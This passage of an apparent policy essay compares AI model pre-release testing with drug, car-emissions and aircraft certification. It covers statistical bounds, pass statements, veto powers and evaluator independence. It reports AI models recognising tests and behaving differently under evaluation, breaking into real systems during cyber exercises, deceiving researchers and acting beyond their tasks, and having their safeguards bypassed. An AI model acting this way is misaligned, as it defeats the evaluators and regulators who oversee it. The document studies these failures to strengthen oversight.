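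In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked only at accelerated approvals and found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes ordinary new warnings as well as boxed ones. Of the drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 92% had a safety action, compared with 62% where the studies did not include them. The FDA may have asked for these analyses when it was already worried, but closer study probably also uncovers more problems. A regulator that monitors AI models well could therefore report more faults than a careless one.

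Even a corrected account of the risks can be wrong. The FDA approved Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, but its maker withdrew it after two cases of an often fatal brain infection. The drug returned to the market after researchers identified risk factors, but new cases appeared in a group thought to be at low risk, as Schwartz and Woloshin note in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*.

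Downing cautioned that his study cannot show whether regulators are finding the right number of problems. He told Brennan that there is "inherent residual uncertainty" about any new drug at approval (*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017). For AI models, we can roughly estimate that uncertainty with simple arithmetic.

### What a clean test result rules out

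Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is therefore about 3 in 1,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation. If *n* is above 30 and none of the *n* trials had a bad outcome, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications.

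If users of a popular model make a million requests of this kind in a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million test attempts without a dangerous answer.

The 3,000 is an upper bound, and a regulator should not present it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can mislead when people use them in further calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate. If an evaluator starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the best estimate after 1,000 clean attempts is about 0.1%, or 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 500, and the true number could be zero.

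All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Testing a thousand rewordings of one request reveals much less than testing a thousand different requests. Attackers, unlike a random sample of users, also look for weak points and try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 230 attempts.

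### The odds over ten years

A second calculation concerns the whole testing regime. Assume that:

- 2% of the models submitted are dangerous enough that they should not pass;
- the tests catch 90% of those;
- evaluators review 40 models a year, and each result is independent of the others.

The chance that any one model is both dangerous and missed is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. Over ten years evaluators review 400 models, so the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.998^400, or about 55%. The result depends heavily on how good the tests are:

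| Share of dangerous models that tests catch | Chance that at least one passes in ten years |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 95% | 33% |
| 99% | 8% |

Nobody knows the real values for AI models, and a dangerous model that passes may never do serious harm. The example shows only that even a competent regime can be more likely than not to pass a dangerous model.

A pass would still be worth having. Under the original assumptions, 1 in 50 submitted models is dangerous. If the tests rarely reject safe models, only about 1 in 490 models that pass is dangerous. People would hear about a single failure, which had a 55% chance of happening, but not about the roughly seven dangerous models that the tests probably stopped.

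Independence is the weakest assumption, because evaluators tend to use similar methods and can share a blind spot. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the tests miss every dangerous model for the whole decade and a 90% chance that they miss none. The chance of at least one dangerous pass then drops to about 10%, but in that case about eight dangerous models will get through. The public would have good reason to treat eight failures with a common cause differently from one isolated miss.

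Before the first failure, a regulator can publish an estimate like this, with its assumptions, and explain what it will do when a pass turns out to be wrong. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* recommends that drug regulators plan for withdrawal as part of their public communication when they approve a drug on incomplete evidence.

### How a dangerous AI model can pass

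Poor instructions, missing tools or too few attempts can make a capable model look harmless during testing, and users will have months after release to find better methods. Tests of safeguards have the same problem. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested had safeguards that people could bypass in some way. The time its testers needed to find a general method of bypassing them rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The safeguards improved, but an evaluator who gave up on the newer model after an hour would have reported that they held.

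Models also behave differently from one run to the next. In 2026 the UK institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that is the true rate, there is a 79% chance that a single run would not show the problem, and a 31% chance that none of five runs would.

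Test conditions may differ from what evaluators believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and found the fourth later while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. An honest report on these tests would have described their conditions wrongly if it had been written before anyone noticed the error.

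After testing, the developer may retrain the model, relax a safeguard or connect the model to email and payment systems. A model that is safe enough when it can only give advice may not be when it controls a company's servers. Testers may also overlook a new group of people who use the model in an unexpected way, much as Dengvaxia's trials did not at first show which children were at risk.

### Models that recognise a test

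A test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in the UK institute's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relies on what the model says could therefore miss most cases.

A test can still be valid if the model recognises it, because the model may behave the same way regardless. But there is evidence that recognition affects behaviour. For its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined signals inside the model and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how behaviour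 changed, or in which direction.

Other experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness in a model, and less common when they added it.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the UK institute's exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.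 Good behaviour then deserves less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

Car regulators faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can damage the lungs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat.

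In official tests, the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected the sequence, it ran the emissions controls properly. On the road it reduced them, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 engineers improved the detection by adding a check of the steering wheel's angle. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Worldwide, the software was in 11 million vehicles, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

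Every official test result was accurate for a car on rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), found the fraud by measuring emissions on the road and published their results in March 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for about 18 months. It admitted in September 2015 that the cars had "defeat devices", according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

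American regulators responded by adding tests to find such devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. The European Union went further by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to meet the NOx limit in ordinary driving, with measuring equipment on board, as well as in the laboratory. European officials had been working on the road test since 2007, and the scandal sped it up.

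They had reason to, because other companies' cars also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT gathered road results for 541 European diesel cars and found that those approved under the older Euro 5 standard emitted about four times the limit on average. The cause was not always a defeat device, since manufacturers could also design cars to do well in an undemanding laboratory test.

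The road test seems to have worked. In *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's laboratory, reports on 117 cars it drove on the road. Some older diesels emitted several grams of NOx per kilometre, although their laboratory limits were 0.18 or 0.08 grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their road limits. Those limits were initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit, to allow for measurement error, but were still far below what many older diesels emitted. The centre helped develop the road test, so it has some interest in the test's success.

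Carmakers may still adapt to the new emissions test. It covers a defined range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. The European Court of Auditors warned that emissions could remain high outside that range and suggested testing cars there too.

AI evaluators can use the same method, varying the tests, keeping some of them secret and comparing the results with behaviour in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to. If the developer discovers this and tells the evaluator, the evaluator can account for it when stating what the pass means. If the developer conceals it, a later failure will look much more like Volkswagen's.

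### A specimen pass statement

A pass statement should be short enough for a hospital manager or journalist to read in full. This example and the model it describes are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | The developer may release Model Q. Evaluators looked for the dangers listed below and the regulator judged the remaining risk acceptable. A pass does not mean that the model is safe in every use. |
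| Version tested | Model Q 4.2, as of 3 February 2027, with its standard safeguards. It could browse the web and run computer code. |
| Dangers covered | Help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and actions that escape human control. |
| Dangers not covered | Wrong medical or legal advice, harm to users' mental health, large groups of copies working together, and dangers nobody had identified by the test date. |
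| Conditions | Evaluators had 30 days. They tested the model with and without its safeguards and ran each test of behaviour 50 times. They checked all network connections themselves. |
| Confidence: cyberattacks | Moderate. With safeguards on, 1,000 varied attempts to get a working attack all failed. For similar attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and an attacker can try many times. |
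| Confidence: biological weapons | Moderate. Specialists spent 400 hours trying to get past the safeguards. They found two methods, which the developer has since blocked. Others probably exist. |
| Confidence: escaping control | Low. The model showed no such behaviour, but it recognised about half of the tests as tests. |
| Disagreement | One of the five reviewers opposed release because of the low confidence on escaping control. |
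| Expiry | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the regulator withdraws the pass. |
| Changes that require a new test | Further training, a weaker safeguard, or any new tool that lets the model act on outside systems. |

The format is partly based on the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms that Schwartz and Woloshin developed. In one of their studies, 97% of participants could read the percentages correctly. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw the box in advertisements chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest in the idea because they co-founded a company in this field. The FDA said it needed at least three more years to consider the box.

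The line on disagreement comes from the case of bevacizumab, a cancer drug that the FDA approved for breast cancer against its advisers' recommendation. The FDA withdrew that approval in 2011 because the benefit had not been confirmed. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* suggests that regulators examine such disagreements and use the reasons for them when they communicate with the public. People who learn of a dissent only after a failure may well suspect a cover-up.

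Other entries are harder to settle. No study shows that six months is the right lifetime for a pass. A short lifetime makes evaluators re-examine the model while it is still widely used, but it also takes up their time. The list of changes that require a new test involves a similar tradeoff. Developers update models often, and if every small adjustment meant 30 more days of testing, they would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones or delay useful repairs. A workable compromise might be for the developer to report every change and for the evaluator to run brief checks before deciding whether a full test is necessary.

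### Whether hedging defeats the purpose

Someone deciding whether to use Model Q may find this statement unhelpful, because it permits release but reports low confidence on one danger and leaves out several others. The decision therefore comes first, in plain words. A hospital that only needs to know whether the model has a pass can stop there, while one that plans to give the model control of its computers can read on and see that the evaluators had little confidence about that kind of use.

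Some people will be less willing to use the model after reading the statement, as happened with candid messages about vaccines. This is a drawback only if their earlier confidence was justified. If a quarter of the public thinks that approved products have no serious dangers, some loss of confidence makes public beliefs more accurate.

Admitting uncertainty early could also help when the regulator later has to change its advice, though the evidence is mixed. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, gave 596 people a piece of health advice and then different advice as the evidence changed. Half saw the uncertainty from the start. Among people initially less inclined to agree with the final advice, seeing the uncertainty raised the odds of greater agreement by 61%. Among those already inclined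 to agree, it seemed to lower them by 46%, but that estimate is imprecise and could reflect no effect. A regulator withdrawing a pass mainly needs to persuade people who had relied on it, and they are closer to the first group. However, the advice was hypothetical and nobody had come to harm, so the study can't show whether a careful statement protects a regulator after a real disaster.

The other worry is that a regulator will use the statement as an excuse. A vague warning such as "AI systems carry risks" makes this easy, because it is consistent with any outcome. Specific claims make it harder because they can be checked. If the statement says that evaluators ran each test 50 times, an investigator can find out whether they did and whether 50 was enough.

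The list of dangers not covered is easier to abuse, because an evaluator could put every difficult danger on it and never be wrong. The law should set a minimum list of dangers that every pass must cover. If a model does serious harm of a kind on the minimum list, that counts as a failure, even if the evaluator stated low confidence.

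## Deciding who can stop a release, and by what deadline

A pass statement like the one for Model Q records a decision that somebody must have the authority to make. A law can leave the release decision to the developer, let a regulator block release, or forbid release until the regulator agrees. It must also specify what happens if the evaluators haven't finished by the deadline.

### Four ways to divide the decision

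| Rule | Who decides | What people will ask after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators only report | The developer | Did they warn the company, and if so why could nobody stop it? |
| The developer must publish its reasons | The developer | Did the company believe its own reasons? |
| The regulator can block | The developer, unless the regulator objects | Did the regulator examine the model or just let it through? |
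| Release needs approval | The regulator | Why did it say yes? |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) combines the first two rules. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. A commentator quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* objected that the plan leaves unclear what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release. Khan (2026), in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, thinks disclosure and later liability could work for most of the risks but are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo the harm.

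If a developer ignores a warning and people die, the evaluators will look competent and the company will take most of the blame. The public may still lose trust in the testing regime, since they will learn that officials saw the danger and had no power to act. Better tests can't address that complaint, because the law would have to give officials that power.

If a regulator can block a release but doesn't have to approve it, it can let a model through without making a visible decision. After a failure, it can then say that it never approved the model, while everyone else assumes that it did. An easy remedy is to require a written decision either way, with reasons given even when the regulator doesn't object.

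Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out several forms that a power to block releases could take. Under one option, the agency could block a release only if reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluation lacked enough time or access, or the evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This limits political discretion but shifts pressure onto the evaluator, whose finding can now trigger a block. A regulator that distrusted a clean report could do little except challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to whatever rule Congress chose, so each has a stake in what it proposes.

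### Thalidomide and the end of automatic approval

Under a 1938 US law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. Congress passed the law, which required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people in 1937. The magazine Asterisk credits much of the public pressure for the law to a government report that highlighted the death of one young girl.

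In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, thought the safety data were poor. For more than a year, while Merrell pressed her superiors, she repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thousands of children in other countries had been harmed.

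Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by using a procedural power to stop the review deadline from running. She never formally refused the drug, although she is famous for doing so. With a less stubborn reviewer, the deadline would have passed and the drug would have gone on sale by default.

Reform of the drug laws was failing in Congress when the *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August and signed the new law in October. It required companies to get the FDA's positive approval and to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

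### Reputation as a source of power

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's influence rests mainly on its reputation for competence and vigilance. That reputation let a fairly small agency control a powerful industry and resist attempts to weaken it, though it also limited what the agency could do. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's stand was the "most vivid event" in building that reputation (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010). According to a review in Jotwell, he thinks many FDA officials shared her rigour and tenacity.

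*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the book as history but finds it less useful for explaining what motivates regulators. In a less flattering account of the same events, officials learned from thalidomide which mistakes end careers. A patient harmed by an approved drug is identifiable and has a lawyer, while one who dies waiting for a good drug usually doesn't know that the delay mattered. An agency that guards its reputation may therefore become too slow without losing public trust.

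Drug approval resembles AI testing in that neither patients nor the users of a model can check the product for themselves, and a regulator who can refuse approval gives the company a reason to produce evidence it would otherwise skip. But drug reviewers have months to assess controlled trials of a product that stays the same after approval, while AI evaluators have weeks to test a changing product with unsettled methods.

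Kelsey's vindication would also be hard to repeat. Thalidomide was on sale in Europe, so Americans could see the harm she had spared them. If a regulator stops a frontier model, no other country will be running it for comparison, and the public will see only a delayed product and an annoyed company. An AI regulator will have to earn credit for its refusals by publishing at least an outline of what it found.

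### Drugs approved just before a deadline

By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. These are now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others, and the agency has to meet them 90% of the time. Missing them put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

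In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many drugs were approved just before the deadline. Those drugs were more likely to have later problems, including safety withdrawals and label changes (Harvard Gazette, 2008). Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

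They then compared 337 drugs by when the FDA approved them. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The second figure may be unreliable because withdrawals are rare, and the separate study of 222 drugs described earlier found only three.

The FDA disputed the 2008 findings. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said managers could miss them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 paper's data contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors, and that after correcting for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had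 been one of the FDA's critics in 2008, so each side was defending a position. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, and some would reach the deadline however carefully the agency worked.

Two other findings make the effect harder to dismiss. The team that followed the 222 drugs also found about twice as many safety events among those approved near a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. About 15% of American approvals came in December, nearly twice what an even spread across the months would give, and approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges had more reported adverse effects. Hurry probably does some harm, but nobody has established how much.

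Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens late in a drug review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. In AI testing, evaluators would write the pass statement and agree on the safeguards at that stage. A legislature also shouldn't make an evaluator's budget depend on meeting deadlines, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while a bad approval may take years to show.

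### When the evaluators run out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI failed to finish testing on time because it lacked staff or equipment. This is close to the American drug law of 1938. Khan objects that such a mandate binds least when the evaluator is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Overload can be common even when an evaluator looks well staffed. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year at random times and each review occupies one team for a full 30 days, the length of the current voluntary federal window. On average about 3.3 models are then under review. If a model that arrives when every team is busy goes out unreviewed, a standard formula from telephone engineering, Erlang's loss formula, gives the share that escapes:

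| Review teams | Share of models released without review |
|---|---|
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 8 | 1% |

Five teams are 50% more than the average workload requires, yet more than five models a year would still escape testing. Real submissions probably cluster, which would let more models through. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with two more models within weeks, and had another planned for October. A developer could also submit during a busy month on purpose, although Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drug companies timed their applications to coincide with the December rush.

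The opposite default, in which silence means refusal, is also dangerous because a government could stop a company's model without any official having to sign an order. It could do this by withholding the evaluators' funding or telling them to do nothing.

A better rule would start the clock only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need, which would give them a version of Kelsey's power. To prevent endless stalling, the evaluators should have to list what is missing once, within a few days. If they still can't finish on time, they get one fixed extension and must publish the reason for it. After that, the regulator has to decide on the evidence it has and say how weak that evidence is. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding-tank" for drugs approved in busy periods, with a second review before final approval. Similarly, an AI model cleared in a rush could go to a limited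 group of users until another team has checked the evaluation.

### Aduhelm and Elevidys

Sometimes reviewers finish their work and their superiors disagree with their conclusions. Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data then showed a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted ten to none, with one uncertain, against treating the better trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

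The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked its advisers to consider approval on that basis, and three of them resigned. Woodcock, by then acting head of the FDA, asked for an outside investigation of the agency's dealings with Biogen, which congressional investigators later criticised as irregular and badly documented. The approval required another trial but gave Biogen until 2030 to report it. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

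There was a more open dispute over Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled his reviewers and approved it for children aged four and five because treated muscles produced a shortened version of a missing protein. A larger trial then missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

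In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's treatment. The FDA asked the company to stop all shipments in July. Sarepta refused, then agreed a few days later. Shipments for patients who could walk soon resumed. In November the agency added a boxed warning and limited the approval to patients who could walk.

Marks had explained both decisions in memos that the FDA published, so anyone could see what he had relied on and how his staff had objected. The reviewers had mainly doubted that the treatment worked, so the deaths do not simply prove them right. But the written record lets people argue about his judgement without guessing at his motives. In the Aduhelm case, the missing records and the late change of argument led people to dispute the agency's good faith as well, and by the working hypothesis above, that kind of doubt is more damaging.

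Senior officials sometimes need to overrule reviewers, who can be too cautious or too attached to one method. But before an official approves a model on grounds the reviewers never considered, the reviewers should get a chance to respond.

### When the developer refuses its own model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

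The decision is evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product despite fast and expensive competition. A regulator loses no sales when it blocks a model, so in this respect a developer's refusal to release one is stronger evidence of restraint.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model does much less for public trust in a testing regime. OpenAI chose the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how many earlier models scored about as badly and were released anyway. A company can also have commercial reasons for dropping a model, particularly one that ignores its users' instructions. Any credit goes to OpenAI. If a later OpenAI model did serious harm, the earlier refusal would be evidence that the company had once been careful, but not that anyone else had checked.

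A mandate could require developers to tell the regulator when they shelve a model for safety reasons, and to show the test results to an outside evaluator. The regulator could then publish yearly counts of the models it cleared, those it cleared after changes, and those developers withdrew. If testing has never changed or stopped a release, the regulator will struggle to convince people after the first failure that the tests were serious.

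### The case against a veto

Delaying a release can also do harm. If a model finds software flaws, holding it back for a month gives attackers with other tools a month's advantage over the people who would use it to repair those flaws. A rival outside the law's reach may also release something similar in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues note that hasty drug approvals could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious, and that their data can't rule this out because they don't measure the benefits. But a review lasting weeks is a far shorter delay than the 33 months that the average drug review took in 1991.

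Political misuse is the more serious objection, and the export controls on Anthropic's models are a recent example. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. The order covered some of Anthropic's own employees, so the company had to switch both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. The government said it was concerned about a published method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received no specific details (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026) and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). When the Commerce Department lifted the controls around the start of July, Anthropic still hadn't been told why they had been imposed (Zafar,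 *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

Khan sees real value in a design that avoids placing "a single government censor" between a company and release. But the government had no testing veto when it issued the June order, and this did not protect Anthropic, because the president had broader powers that required less explanation. A narrow veto could be safer than the present position if it came with the protections in Anthropic's framework, published two days before the order, which include the same standards for all models of equal capability and a fast route to the courts. The agency might also have to sue before it could block a release. In an emergency it could act immediately, but the block would lapse unless a court upheld it. A president could still use export controls again, but courts and the public would have a standard to compare the order with.

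The last objection is that a government that approves a model shares the blame when the model fails. Officials may then defend the approval to protect themselves when the public needs them to be candid. A later government may call the approval corrupt, as happened with Dengvaxia. Leaving the decision to developers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since people will blame a government that tested a model and didn't stop its release. The power to block a release seems worth that risk for the most dangerous models, but for ordinary updates it is probably enough for the developer to publish its reasons.

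### Rules for decisions that may turn out wrong

Whoever decides whether to stop a release should write down their reasons and the best evidence against the decision before release, and give a dated copy to someone who can't alter it. An investigator can then separate what officials knew from what they learned later, and honest officials have some protection against being judged in hindsight.

Reviewers who disagree should be able to record their objections in their own words, not just through a manager's summary. Publishing their names might deter junior staff or invite harassment, so the public version could include their arguments without their names.

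Conditions on a release need short deadlines. Nine years was far too long for Aduhelm's follow-up trial, and it would span many generations of AI models. If a developer promises further tests within 90 days and doesn't deliver them, its permission should automatically shrink to the previous, smaller group of users. An overloaded evaluator should get an extension because the developer can't fix that delay, but a developer can usually fix a delay it causes itself.

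Staged release gives a regulator options between approving a model for everyone and blocking it. A model might go first to a few hundred vetted organisations, then to paying customers, then to the public, with a decision before each step. The thalidomide case shows how early access can go wrong. While Kelsey held up the application, Merrell gave the drug to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental product, which the law allowed, and some American babies were born with the same defects. Many of those doctors kept poor records, so officials struggled to trace the women who had taken it. An early stage is useful only if the developer knows who has the model, reports what goes wrong, and cannot begin the next stage until someone has read the reports.

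## Choosing, paying and checking the evaluators

Most proposals for AI testing call for "independent" evaluators, but independence involves several conditions, and an evaluator may meet some without meeting the others. An auditor may see everything inside a company and still lose the contract for writing a harsh report. A government office may take no money from developers yet answer to a politician who wants the model released. Independence is easier to check one condition at a time.

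| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Selection | Does the developer choose its evaluator? |
| Payment | Does the evaluator's income depend on pleasing the developer? |
| Dismissal | Who can end the contract or remove the person in charge, and must they give reasons? |
| Access | Which models, records and staff can the evaluator see as of right? |
| Publication | Who can delay, cut or suppress the findings? |
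| Later jobs | How soon can an evaluator's staff join a company they have assessed? |
| Checking | Does anyone repeat the evaluator's tests or inspect its files? |

An outsider can answer most of these questions from laws, contracts and accounts, without guessing at anyone's motives. Journalists will ask all of them after a failure, and one bad answer can make an honest mistake look like an integrity failure.

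### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres.

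The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. It used to appoint individual company engineers, who dealt with it directly, but from 2009 Boeing chose the engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. A 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general shows that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

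Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Around the same time, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA's training officials agreed without knowing that Boeing had expanded it. In a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about that session, but the House transportation committee, in its final report on the MAX (2020), found no evidence that they told the agency.

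The delegated employees may have felt unable to speak freely. The House committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was also at fault. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not communicate enough to see its importance. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

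After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after Canada did, and kept it out of service until November 2020.

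Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. The law also penalises managers who interfere with those employees, protects whistleblowers, and limits the FAA's ability to delegate approval of new and critical design features before it has reviewed them.

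Congress kept delegation, and there was a case for doing so. No large American airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, a period in which manufacturers certified much of their own work. Company engineers usually know an aircraft better than any official. But in 2024 an expert panel required by the new law reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left managers room to retaliate against the employees acting for the FAA.

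### Trust in the FAA after the crashes

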